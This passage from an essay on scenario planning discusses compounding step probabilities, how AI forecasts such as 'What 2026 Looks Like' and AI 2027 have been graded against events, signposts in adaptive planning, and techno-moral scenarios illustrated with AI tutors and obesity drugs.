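| Step | Chance that the story has got this far |
|---|---|
| Reliable glasses reach the market by 2029 | 80% |
| The university allows them in practical classes | 64% |
| Most students use them | 51% |
| Pass rates rise | 41% |
| The budget holder cuts the demonstrators' hours | 33% |
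| Students get little practice without the glasses | 26% |
| Hospitals ban the glasses | 21% |
| Graduates can't keep a cell culture alive | 17% |

If a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole path has only about a 17% chance (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168). For the path to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 92%. Someone who reads the steps one at a time may agree with all of them and so overestimate the chance of reaching the ending this way.

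The 80% already takes the earlier steps into account, so the staff can't argue that the story is more likely than 17% because each event leads to the next. At 17%, it may still be more likely than any other single path, which would make it a sensible one to write about, but there would be an 83% chance of something else happening.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) see a related problem in the debate about whether AI could wipe out humanity. They cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who criticised what he called the "if and then" argument. Someone arguing this way first claims that if a technology arrived, it would cause a certain problem, then a few sentences later drops the "if" and treats the problem as needing action now. In the table, this would mean arguing about the graduates as if the first seven steps had already happened.

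Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the risk of human extinction from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They searched in September 2024, so they did not cover *AI 2027*, and they included only journals in two large databases, which left out the think-tank reports and blogs where most detailed scenarios appear. They also argue that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. That makes Tetlock's result more troubling, because a good story can make a future seem more plausible than it is. But they are too pessimistic about individual steps, some of which people can check now, as the staff can by checking with the budget holder.

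### What an unlikely story is good for

One reply is that a scenario can reveal a missing step even if it is unlikely to happen. A fire drill can uncover a locked exit in a building that never burns down. Likewise, the working group's story about examinations exposed an existing gap in a lecturer's authority, even if nobody ever makes the complaint in the story.

This reply is sound, though it proves less than planners may want. If a meteorite hits the teaching laboratory, the practical examination can't take place, so the plan for the examination has a gap there too, but nobody would spend money on closing it. An unlikely story can reveal a gap, but whether to repair it depends on how likely the trouble is, how much harm it would do and how burdensome the repair would be. A rough idea of the probability is enough for an easy repair, such as adding foreign subsidiaries to a treaty, but a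 drastic one, such as halting the development of a useful technology, requires a much better estimate, which the story can't provide.

Another reply is that a recommendation may not depend on the whole path. Securing the demonstrators' hours guards against the cut, which the story reaches in 33 cases out of 100 by the figures in the table. In the other 67, the department might still lose the hours for ordinary reasons, such as a fall in student numbers. If that happened in half of those, the total chance of a cut would be about 66%, nearly four times the chance of the full story.

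This is the strongest reply, but it requires an estimate for the paths nobody wrote down. The "half" in this example is invented, and the staff would have to look at past budgets to replace it. They can't get the figure by counting scenarios, because a team chooses which futures to write.

Probability also favours warnings over plans, because a warning can come true by many routes, while a plan usually needs every step to work. If *AI 2040* depended on eight steps, each with an 80% chance of working, it would fail 83% of the time unless it included alternatives for the steps that went wrong. Playing the plan through and repairing one gap helps, but making one of the eight steps certain would only raise the chance of success from 17% to 21%.

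Advocates of long scenarios add that detail makes errors easier to find. This is true of details that readers can check, such as how many months a rival is behind, who signs an order or how much money a university saves. The missing premise about the alien legislator was easy to find for the same reason. Other details, such as a character's name or the weather on the day of the crisis, are like Norton's brass meter. They give readers nothing useful to check, and may make the scene feel more real than the argument behind it justifies.

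Even useful detail helps only if someone checks it for errors, and a reader caught up in a good story may not. Writers could make checking easier by listing the premises beside the story, with a source for each and a probability for those that are uncertain. A critic could then dispute one premise without writing a competing scenario. If the recommendation is less convincing without the names and dialogue, it was probably relying on them.

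### Four kinds of claim

People who defend scenarios and people who distrust them often have different claims in mind. The biology department's staff could make any of these four after playing their story through:

| Claim | In the department's case |
|---|---|
| These assumptions conflict | The staff assume that nobody will test students without the glasses, and that the pass rates will reveal any loss of unaided skill |
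| This plan has a gap | The department plans an unaided examination but has not secured the demonstrators who would prepare students for it |
| This is possible | Students could pass every examination and still be unable to keep a cell culture alive |
| This will happen | Hospitals will ban the glasses |

A play-through is best at showing that assumptions conflict. If students wear the glasses in every examination, the pass rates measure what they can do with help, not what they could do alone. The staff can establish this by reasoning, and no survey or probability would make it more certain. They still have to decide which assumption to give up, as Galileo's readers did, and they should also check that they haven't overlooked another way out. An ancient thought experiment imagines someone throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. Either it flies on or something beyond the edge stops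 it, so there can't be an edge, and space must be infinite. Brown notes that people have since learned to conceive of a space that is finite but has no edge, like the surface of a ball.

A played-through scenario can also show that a plan has a gap, if the situation in the story could really arise. If the staff later learn that a contract protects the budget for demonstrators, they will have found that their description of the plan was incomplete, which is also worth knowing.

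A story can show how a result might come about and correct people who had dismissed it without thinking. But a team can tell a story without noticing a contradiction even when the events couldn't happen, as with the motor that powers itself. The staff have a fairly good case that their scenario is possible, because each step resembles something they have seen, such as students who rely on a calculator and can't do the sum without it. The case is weaker for a step that resembles nothing anyone has seen, and whoever proposes it should say only that she knows of no reason why it couldn't happen.

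A play-through alone can't support the claim that something will happen. It can break the forecast into smaller questions and show which matter most, but the answers have to come from outside the story. In this case the staff could ask a few hospitals whether they already restrict phones and cameras in their laboratories, and why.

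## How earlier scenarios compared with events

Some AI scenarios describe years that have since passed, so readers can compare them with what happened. The comparison matters most for scenarios meant as forecasts, but even a set of contrasting futures should include something close to the actual outcome.

### Keeping score

Probability forecasts are the easiest to score. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the biology department gives a 60% chance that half the country's departments will allow smart glasses, it scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if they do and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if they don't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

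A story that puts dates on events rarely gives a probability for each one, so graders count the share of its claims that came true. They can also compare the story's pace with the actual pace of events. If a story has reliable glasses reaching the market after 20 months and they arrive after 25, events have moved at 80% of the story's pace (20 ÷ 25). Graders usually judge a set of contrasting futures by whether one of them, or a mixture, resembles what happened.

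Nobody can convert one of these scores into another, because each rewards something different and has its own weakness:

| Score | What it rewards | How a poor forecaster could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Probabilities close to the outcomes | Answer only easy questions |
| Share of claims that came true | Correct details | Include many safe claims |
| Pace | Correct timing along the predicted path | Measure only what is moving quickly |
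| Coverage | A wide enough range of futures | Make the futures so broad that something must fit |

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that goes year by year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades its first three years. The grader, who was not involved in writing the story, found 35 claims definite enough to check (the totals below correct a small adding error in the original):

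| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | **19** |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | **9** |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | **7** |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | **35** |

Overall, 54% of the claims were right, but the share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Whether 54% is good depends on how sure Kokotajlo was of each claim, and the story doesn't include his probabilities. He would have expected this result if he gave each claim about an even chance, but he was badly overconfident if he was 90% sure of each.

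The grader also rated how hard each claim was to make, from things everyone already knew to things no trend suggested. All seven wrong claims were rated at least speculative, so Kokotajlo got none of the easy ones wrong. But the exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

Several of Kokotajlo's successful predictions were specific. He wrote that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recover their training costs within about a year, when few people expected that. For 2025, he predicted that developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" where several copies divide up the work. This is close to today's reasoning models and AI agents. He also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant,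 which Collier (2026) calls "spot-on" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

The story was most clearly wrong about politics. It has AI propaganda and censorship spreading so far that Western liberals and conservatives end up using separate technology, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably just wrong about this. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it generally got worse that year. He thought companies would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. Companies did produce agents, but they trained them on mathematics, programming and web research.

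Collier and the 2025 grader disagree about Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would release a substantially bigger model in 2024. The grader lists it among his most impressive predictions, while Collier counts it as a miss because some developers did train bigger models that year. "Substantially" is vague enough to support both views, and a few such words could noticeably change a count of 35.

The grader had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society. Kokotajlo worked out what engineers would try next with the tools they already had, and several companies were trying the obvious next step at the same time. The propaganda story depended on what political movements and technology companies would want, and some of the companies changed sides. A planner who wants advice for schools or governments needs the social claims to be right too.

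Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his first scenario, then immediately takes this back and lists exceptions. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024 as in the scenario. Kokotajlo himself told Collier that he got lucky with the exact years, and that his record should make people trust him somewhat more, but not without limit.

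### *AI 2027* against 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, so it's fair to judge the story by its dates. However, 2027 was the year they thought most likely for very advanced AI, and their median estimate was later, so they would have expected events to move somewhat more slowly than in the story.

That is what happened in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the comparisons behind that figure, along with one about the race between companies, are:

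| | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| The leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The headline figure of 65% depends on how the team combined its measures. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within each category first to stop that subject from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

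Measured progress can depend heavily on which version of a forecast it is compared with. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete was growing at 104% of the pace in the team's central model for an *AI 2027* future, but at 66% of the pace in the graph the team originally published, which contained an error and showed a steeper curve.

A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the headline relied on measures such as test scores and data centres, while the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, had made only 17% of the predicted progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they had thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and would make it 1.6 times as fast by the end of the year, but now think the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35.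 The speed-up grew by 0.05 of an expected 0.3, or 17%, from the old starting point, but by 0.25, or 83%, from the new one. The reply explains the low number, but it also means that they misjudged how much AI was already speeding up research when they wrote the story, and nobody can observe that speed-up directly even now.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70 and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including those about test scores in mid-2025, so the increase doesn't by itself show that events sped up. One of the removed predictions, for SWE-bench Verified, was among the worst misses in the first grading.

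They also report misses that matter more than the percentage. In the story, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but there is no sign that this has happened. The leading companies are also less secure than OpenBrain, because they can't yet protect themselves against their own AI agents. The story was closer on Chinese models, which it placed about six months behind the best American ones, compared with a gap of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To use a pace figure is to assume that events follow the predicted path and differ only in speed. If China never consolidates its projects, later events may diverge from the story, since OpenBrain's decision to carry on depends on having a determined rival close behind.

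The company FutureSearch, which worked on the forecasts published with *AI 2027*, had always expected slower progress than the main authors. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) still finds that many events resemble the story. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program. Anthropic reported the same of Claude Mythos Preview, which it then released to only about 40 organisations. FutureSearch moved its own forecast for AI that outperforms the best programmers from 2032 to 2031.

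Some of FutureSearch's other parallels are looser. In the story's version of 2027, the leading company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to February 2026, when the American government called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told federal agencies to stop using its models. Both involve safety and loyalty, but the story describes a company acting against its own employees, not a government blacklisting a company. Someone who looks for parallels after the event can usually find a few. FutureSearch says stories are hard to grade because it can't measure how many details were right or how close they were.

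The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a less favourable verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures up to October 2026. He compares the predictions in *AI 2027* with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their employees' actual research. The tasks it could manage there were much shorter than predicted, and at OpenAI the gap grew between June and October. In his view, AI researchers test models mostly on tidy tasks with a clear right answer, which makes the models look more capable than they are at messy work.

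News the next month seemed to favour the scenario. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. Kokotajlo then said that AI would, after all, start improving itself explosively in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that dates should move earlier but still puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%.

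METR's finding doesn't refute Naam, because it also rests on scores from well-defined tests, and Anthropic withheld the most important data from the published report. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic because the company had not released the kind he needed. Kokotajlo's statement is a new forecast, so it can't count as a success for the old one.

### The British scenarios of 2023

Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) presents the set of five futures that the office drew up quickly for an international summit in November 2023. They describe 2030, so only an interim check is possible. The office scored each future from 1 to 5, and two of the columns are enough to show a problem:

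| Scenario | Capability | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 |

Every scenario scores either 1 or 5 for access, so powerful AI is either in a few hands or available to nearly everyone. By 2026, access was somewhere in between. A few companies dominated the development of the best models, while Chinese developers published models that anyone could download and that were only months behind. No single scenario describes this situation, though a reader could combine two of them to get it, and the office expected the real future to have features of all five. The 2026 edition does use middle scores for access.

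AI Disappoints is the scenario least like events so far. In it, AI improves only somewhat after the early 2020s, and investors turn to other things. But the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and the best models went from completing programming tasks that take a person minutes to completing ones that take about twelve hours. Progress could still slow before 2030, but even the slowest future in the new edition starts from much better AI, so the bottom of the old range is probably out of date.

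The Government Office for Science says it replaced the set because AI had become far more capable, investment and use had grown, and international politics had changed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 that had cost much less to train than Western ones, and American policy moved from safety towards growth. But the office kept almost the same uncertainties, which suggests that it had asked useful questions in 2023, even though some of its answers became outdated within three years.

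The 2023 report warned that parts of the set might soon be out of date. It also deliberately left out futures that were mostly favourable, to give policymakers problems to solve, and assumed that the British government would do nothing new, an assumption it called implausible. If AI turns out well by 2030 because governments acted, the set will not have covered what happened, but it may still have helped. The office says that departments have used the scenarios widely. That shows demand, but showing that the scenarios were useful would require evidence that they improved some decision.

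### Forecasters over the same years

Scenario writers look better or worse depending on what others expected at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repeat of a question from the opening round in summer 2025, so the panel's own record is still short.

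An older result suggests that such groups underestimate AI progress. In the 2022 tournament where specialists and superforecasters debated the risk of extinction, they also estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put it at about 2% and the specialists at about 9%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the forecasts had Brier scores of about 0.96 and 0.83, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. One question is weak evidence, since events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2% chance still happen one time in fifty. But the organisers later found that both groups had also underestimated progress on other AI tests, the superforecasters by more.

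Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same order over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what those executives expected in six months usually took six to 18 months, so events moved at 33 to 100% of the pace they expected. That range includes every overall estimate for *AI 2027*. Todd also graded his own forecasts and found them too slow.

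Forecasts for 2025 alone, though, were too high on some measures and too low on others. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents to one forecasting survey expected a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, when the actual score was 81%. The same respondents expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. *AI 2027* also overestimated the test score, but was nearly right about the leading company's revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* warns against reading much into that year's overestimates, partly because people can agree about test scores and still disagree about how soon AI will match humans.

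The scenario writers probably did at least as well as most forecasters on the general speed of AI progress, but this doesn't show that writing a story made them more accurate. Kokotajlo already followed the field closely and expected fast progress, so he might have made equally good forecasts without writing a story.

### What weakens the record

The record is a handful of cases, and two of the best known come from the same author, Kokotajlo. People still read "What 2026 Looks Like" largely because much of it came true. Suppose 100 people had written such stories in 2021, each with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck. About five would now look impressive, and hardly anyone would look up the other 95. Kokotajlo says that such detailed stories are quite rare, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but nobody has counted them.

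The *AI 2027* team also does much of the grading itself. They publish their calculations and often mark themselves down, but they still choose the measures, the weights and what to drop. Their biggest numerical error in August was about how much the public cares about AI. They then asked whether they had picked the wrong survey, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but they would have had less reason to question a survey that matched their forecast.

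Outside grading has its own problems. *How did Leo do?* grades another well-known set of AI predictions, from the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", and readers discussing it argued most about whether the essay had been right about freely available models. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely. Counting correct claims without accounting for this difference favors authors who make vague ones.

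A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that *AI 2027* contains two stories. AI improves much as before until early 2027, and then it suddenly transforms AI research and most office work. Graders have so far assessed only the first story. Good marks for it are some evidence that the authors understand the field, but weak evidence for the second story, which depends on events that nobody has yet seen.

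A scenario can also change the events it describes. The American vice president and people who build AI have read *AI 2027*. The story will look more accurate than it was if a company hurries because it expects a race, and less accurate if a government prevents a disaster because it read about one, even though the story did more good in that case. *AI 2027* says it doesn't recommend the future it describes, but readers may still act on it.

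### What a fair test would need

A fair test of a scenario would start before anyone knows the outcome. Authors would number their claims, give each a date and a probability, and name the source that will settle it. Forecasters who had not read the scenario would answer the same questions, and a simple extension of current trends would provide a third set of answers. Graders who did not know who wrote each answer would score everything, including claims that later looked badly worded. Above all, the test would have to include every scenario submitted, however obscure.

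Part of this work could be automated. The 2025 grader used a language model, o3-mini, to find the predictions in Kokotajlo's story, and accepted 23 of the 29 it returned. The model was much worse at judging them. Its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it gave a verdict on a prediction for 2030, which could not yet be judged. The model had no web access, so a newer one with a search tool would probably do better.

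Even this test couldn't score a whole story. The biology department could give each of its eight steps an 80% chance of happening, assuming the earlier steps had happened. A step would then get a Brier score of 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't, but it couldn't be scored if an earlier step hadn't happened. For example, if the budget holder never cuts the demonstrators' hours, nobody will find out whether the cut would have left students with too little practice.

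A more useful test of scenarios meant to improve plans wouldn't require waiting to see what happens. Researchers could give 40 planning teams the same draft policy and randomly choose 20 to play through a scenario, while the others spent the same time discussing the draft as usual. Officials who didn't know which teams had played the scenario would then judge how many real gaps each team had found. This would show whether playing through a scenario finds more gaps than an ordinary meeting does, though not whether the scenario will come true.

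## How projections, values and objectives are revised

After playing through a scenario, a team usually wants to change something. The biology staff might stop believing that reliable smart glasses will be on sale by 2029, drop the yearly exam taken without the glasses, or decide that independence matters less than they thought. Each of these changes needs a different kind of reason.

### What counts as a reason

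The staff should revise a projection when an observation contradicts it. If no company has shown a working prototype by the end of 2028, students will probably not be wearing the glasses in 2029, whatever the staff prefer.

To revise an objective, the staff need an observation, and they need to remember what the objective was for. Suppose that nearly all students pass the yearly test because they memorise its one procedure the week before. The department has reached its objective, but the students still can't rescue a culture that behaves unexpectedly. The test no longer serves its purpose of making students independent, so the staff should replace it.

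No observation can contradict a value in this way. To revise values, philosophers often use reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases. When the two conflict, they change whichever seems less well founded, and they repeat this until the two are consistent.

The staff might start from the principle that a biologist should be able to do all her work unaided. But nobody thinks less of a biologist who needs a microscope, so they narrow the principle to noticing when an experiment is going wrong and knowing what to do about it. They then try the harder case of a colour-blind student who uses the glasses to read a dye. The liquid in which cells grow often contains this dye, which turns yellow when the liquid becomes too acidic. The staff think she is as independent as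 anyone else, because she still decides what the colour means. They therefore allow aids that help a student to see but not aids that tell her what to do.

Critics of the method say that people who share a prejudice can end up with a consistent version of it. Its defenders recommend considering rival principles, facts about how society works, and the judgements of people who started with different views. This makes a prejudice harder to overlook, though two groups may still settle on different principles.

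A team can also make the mistake of using a reason for one kind of change to justify another. For example, it might give up on independence just because hospitals turn out to welcome the glasses.

### Signposts and decisions made in advance

People often explain away observations that contradict their projections. Planners can guard against this by naming signposts in advance and the decision each one should trigger.

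James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners search an existing plan for assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning they could plausibly turn out false during the plan's lifetime. For each assumption, they choose a signpost and look for a shaping action to make it more likely to hold and a hedging action to prepare for its failure.

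Suppose a school authority has decided to introduce AI tutors gradually, after trials in a few schools suggested that its checks would work. It tests each new version for a term, about three months, before pupils get it. This works only if major versions come out about once a year, and AI companies often release them faster than that. The authority could use a second major version within six months as its signpost. As a shaping action, it could negotiate a contract that lets schools keep an old version for a year. As a hedge, it could prepare tests of what pupils can do without AI, which remain useful whichever version pupils have.

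Adaptive policy pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and other Dutch researchers developed for water management, add a map of what to do next. Planners mark the point at which each measure stops working, such as half a metre of sea-level rise for a particular dike, and the measures they could switch to. Because a new barrier takes years to build, they have to decide well before the sea reaches that point.

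The school authority can work out its deadline, as some invented numbers show. Suppose homework stops being a useful measure of learning once tutors can do 90% of it, and the authority needs 12 months to prepare supervised tests instead. Tutors can now do 60%, and the share rises by two points a month. They will reach 90% in 15 months, so the authority has three months to decide, and its signpost should be 66%. If the share rises by four points a month, the signpost should be 42% (90 − 12 × 4), which the tutors have already passed.

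Signposts therefore work less well for AI than for sea-level rise, which planners usually have decades to respond to. The board can shorten the switch by writing the tests now, before it knows whether it will need them. If the switch then takes only two months, the signpost moves to 82%, even at the faster pace.

The board also has to see the signpost in time. If it waited for published studies of what tutors can do, the evidence lag might use up all the warning time it had gained. It could instead test the current tutor on a sample of real homework every month, which would take an afternoon.

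### Stories about values

Planners use signposts to detect when a projection has failed, but they also need a way to notice how a technology might affect what people care about. In 2007 Lisa Nathan, Predrag Klasnja and Batya Friedman proposed value scenarios for this purpose. Designers often write short stories in which one person uses a new product successfully. A value scenario also covers people who are affected without using the product, and describes widespread use over many years. The writer then looks for effects on society as a whole and considers what they mean for people's values.

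A designer's usual story about an AI tutor might describe a girl who is stuck on fractions and gets a clear explanation. In a value scenario, every child in her city has had a tutor for ten years. The homework clubs have closed for lack of demand, her parents no longer know what she is learning, and a classmate whose phone is broken has nobody to ask. This version raises questions about fairness and family life that the first story left out.

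The writer of such a story can still judge everything by the values of her own time. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, criticises scenario studies for often treating moral beliefs as unaffected by technology. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (2010), Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding therefore propose a framework for scenarios in which moral views change along with the technology. People now usually call these techno-moral scenarios.

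Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009) use the contraceptive pill in *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* to explain how a technology can affect morality. The pill made it easier for Western women to claim sexual autonomy, and harder for others to argue against it, because people already recognised autonomy as a value. In a patriarchal society, they say, the same pill could deepen women's subjection by making their bodies permanently available. A technology can thus make some moral positions easier to defend, but it doesn't determine which of them people will accept.

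Arnaldi (2018), in *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios*, describes how writers usually construct such a scenario:

1. They sketch the current moral landscape, including what people believe about the technology or similar ones, and how earlier disputes ended.
2. They imagine the disputes that the new technology could cause, and several ways in which each might end.
3. They weigh the arguments and choose plausible endings. They can then repeat the last two steps to move further into the future.

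Scenario writers borrow arguments from past disputes to keep their imagination in check. Swierstra and colleagues find that promoters of a new technology usually begin with a promise. Critics ask whether the promise is realistic, whether the side effects will outweigh the benefits, whether the same benefits could be achieved in a better way, and whether they are benefits at all. Later disputes are often about rights, who gains and who loses, and what makes a good life. Someone writing about AI tutors could use the same list, although it would not help her anticipate an argument that nobody has made before.

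### Three futures for obesity

In *Obesity in 2020*, Swierstra and Keulartz (2011) worked through a complete case of how genomics, the study of all of a person's genes together, might change moral views about being overweight.

A scenario exercise on obesity and genomics began with three views that already competed in public debate. One blamed obesity on the individual, another on the environment, including food companies and advertisers, and another on the body itself. The exercise then focused on one major uncertainty, whether genomics would only help people prevent obesity or would also produce a pill against it. The same questions applied to each future: what the technology makes possible, which new rights and duties follow, who becomes responsible, who pays and who benefits, and how people's ideas of themselves and of a good life change.

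In the future with a pill, the answers develop like this:

1. A small group of patients can't lose weight by changing their behaviour, so the government subsidises a drug for them.
2. Other people discover the drug and buy it online to stay slim without effort.
3. Obesity changes from a sin into a disease. Because users pay for their own pills, nobody can accuse them of burdening others.
4. The pressure on food companies and governments disappears, and many people come to see exercise as a waste of time.
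5. Poor people can't afford the pill, so obesity becomes a mark of low income. Some moralists insist that a healthy weight counts only if someone has earned it, while critics on the left complain of a technological fix for a social problem.

The other two futures have no pill, but they differ in whom society holds responsible for obesity. In one, people have learned to leave social problems to the individual. They can learn from genetic tests how to avoid obesity, so those who become obese anyway lose their claim to other people's help. In the other, voters are tired of privatisation, and several obese customers have sued fast-food companies. The same genetic knowledge makes it harder for companies to deny responsibility, and the state screens the whole population. A planner who knew only what the science would achieve could not tell which of these societies to prepare for.

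Each story's narrator shares the winning view and mocks the losers. Swierstra and Keulartz wrote the stories this way so they could explore the three moral positions without committing to any of them. The stories are uncomfortable to read because the narrators are so pleased with how things turned out.

No such pill existed in 2020. Effective weight-loss injections soon became popular, but they came from research on gut hormones, not from genomics. UnHerd (2025) reports that the United States approved a pill version of one of them, Wegovy, in December 2025. It also criticizes a familiar belief that technology can solve complex human problems, and the critics in the story say much the same. BBC's *How will weight-loss drugs change our relationship with food?* reports that the drugs are already overturning the belief that obesity is simply a moral failing.

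The story with the pill was wrong about the date and the science but seems to have been roughly right about the moral change. This is only modest evidence for the method, because the story was one of three and was not presented as the most likely. The British government also suggested that the drugs could help obese people off benefits and back into work. That sounds more like the story about individual responsibility, in which the chance to avoid obesity becomes a duty.

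### The school authority's revision log

A team that repeatedly changes its assumptions can easily forget why it made a recommendation. It can prevent this by keeping a log that records the date of each change, what changed and why, who decided, which recommendations are affected, and what would reverse the change.

The school authority starts with the projection that AI tutors will improve steadily, the objective of higher test scores, and the value of independence. It recommends checking each new version before pupils use it, introducing the AI tutors one year group at a time, testing pupils regularly without AI, and keeping some human tutors.

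Entry 1 records a failed projection. The supplier releases a second major version after four months, and the signpost shows that tutors are improving faster than the board assumed. Checking each version takes three months, so pupils would have only one month with it before the next came out. The board therefore stops checking the tutors and relies on testing the pupils. These tests measure the same skills whichever tutor the pupils use, so they avoid the problem that moved gradual introduction out of first place in the regret table.

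**Entry 2: the board replaces an objective.** Pupils take the authority's ordinary tests on laptops with the tutor switched on. After a year, their average score has risen from 62 to 74, but on the same kind of test without the tutor it has fallen from 62 to 57. The board has met its objective of higher test scores, but the pupils have become less independent, so it changes the objective to better unaided performance. It also decides not to give the tutor to any more year groups until the unaided scores recover.

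In Entry 3, parents in a poor district object to the delay. Richer families already pay for a tutor at home, so the board's caution affects only children whose parents can't afford one. Holding the tutors back seems necessary for independence, but equal access seems to require giving them to everyone now.

The board cannot settle this by measurement, so it imagines two schools. In the first, every pupil has the same tutor, but nobody can write a paragraph alone. The board finds this unacceptable even though access is equal. In the second, half the pupils have private tutors who explain but never do the work for them, and only those pupils learn to write well. The board rejects this too and concludes that it really wants every pupil to have a fair chance of learning to work alone.

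The board therefore gives all year groups an AI tutor at the same time, but limits it to explaining rather than writing answers, and sends the human tutors first to pupils who get the least help at home. This means the board can no longer compare year groups with and without the AI tutor. The new principle also leaves part of the conflict unresolved. Pupils with an unrestricted AI tutor at home can still let it do their homework, and the board still has to decide how much to spend on those who have no help at all.

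The log shows what happened to each recommendation:

| Recommendation | Tutors improve faster | Unaided performance replaces test scores | Independence conflicts with equal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each new version first | Dropped | – | – |
| Introduce tutors one year group at a time | Kept | Kept, on condition that unaided scores recover | Dropped |
| Test pupils regularly without AI | Kept | Kept, now the main measure | Kept |
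| Keep some human tutors | Kept | Kept | Kept, first for pupils with the least help at home |

Human tutors and tests taken without AI remain worthwhile under all three changes. The board has good reason to fund them first, since their value doesn't depend on how fast AI tutors improve or on one view of fairness. But these changes don't cover every possibility. If the board became convinced that pupils would never need to work without AI, the tests would lose much of their purpose.

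### Learning or surrender

People who give up a value because they expect the future to be hostile to it may be fooling themselves. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to describe people who adapt their wishes to what they can get. A school that can't stop its pupils from using AI may likewise persuade itself that writing was never very important.

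But not every change of mind is of this kind. Women who claimed sexual autonomy after the pill arrived were acting on a value that had been much harder to live by before, not giving in to a pharmaceutical product. A technology can also strengthen a value that is already widespread. In the genetic testing scenario in *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality* (Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink, 2010), the tests increasingly become a matter of private choice, which reinforces people's claim to decide for themselves.

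One way to tell whether a change in values is learning or surrender is to ask whether the reason for it would still be convincing if the old value were easy to keep. Suppose a school stops caring about neat handwriting because typed text communicates just as well. That reason would hold even if handwriting lessons were free. If the school stops caring about unaided writing because it can't catch students who cheat, that shows only that its rules don't work, and it should look for better ones. The school authority's third entry passes this test because the two imaginary schools would trouble the board whatever the tutors cost.

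The test isn't foolproof, because people are good at finding respectable reasons for what they already wanted to do. Critics can get some help from the log. If it shows that a board dropped a value a month after failing to reach the objective that served it, critics should ask for a very good explanation.

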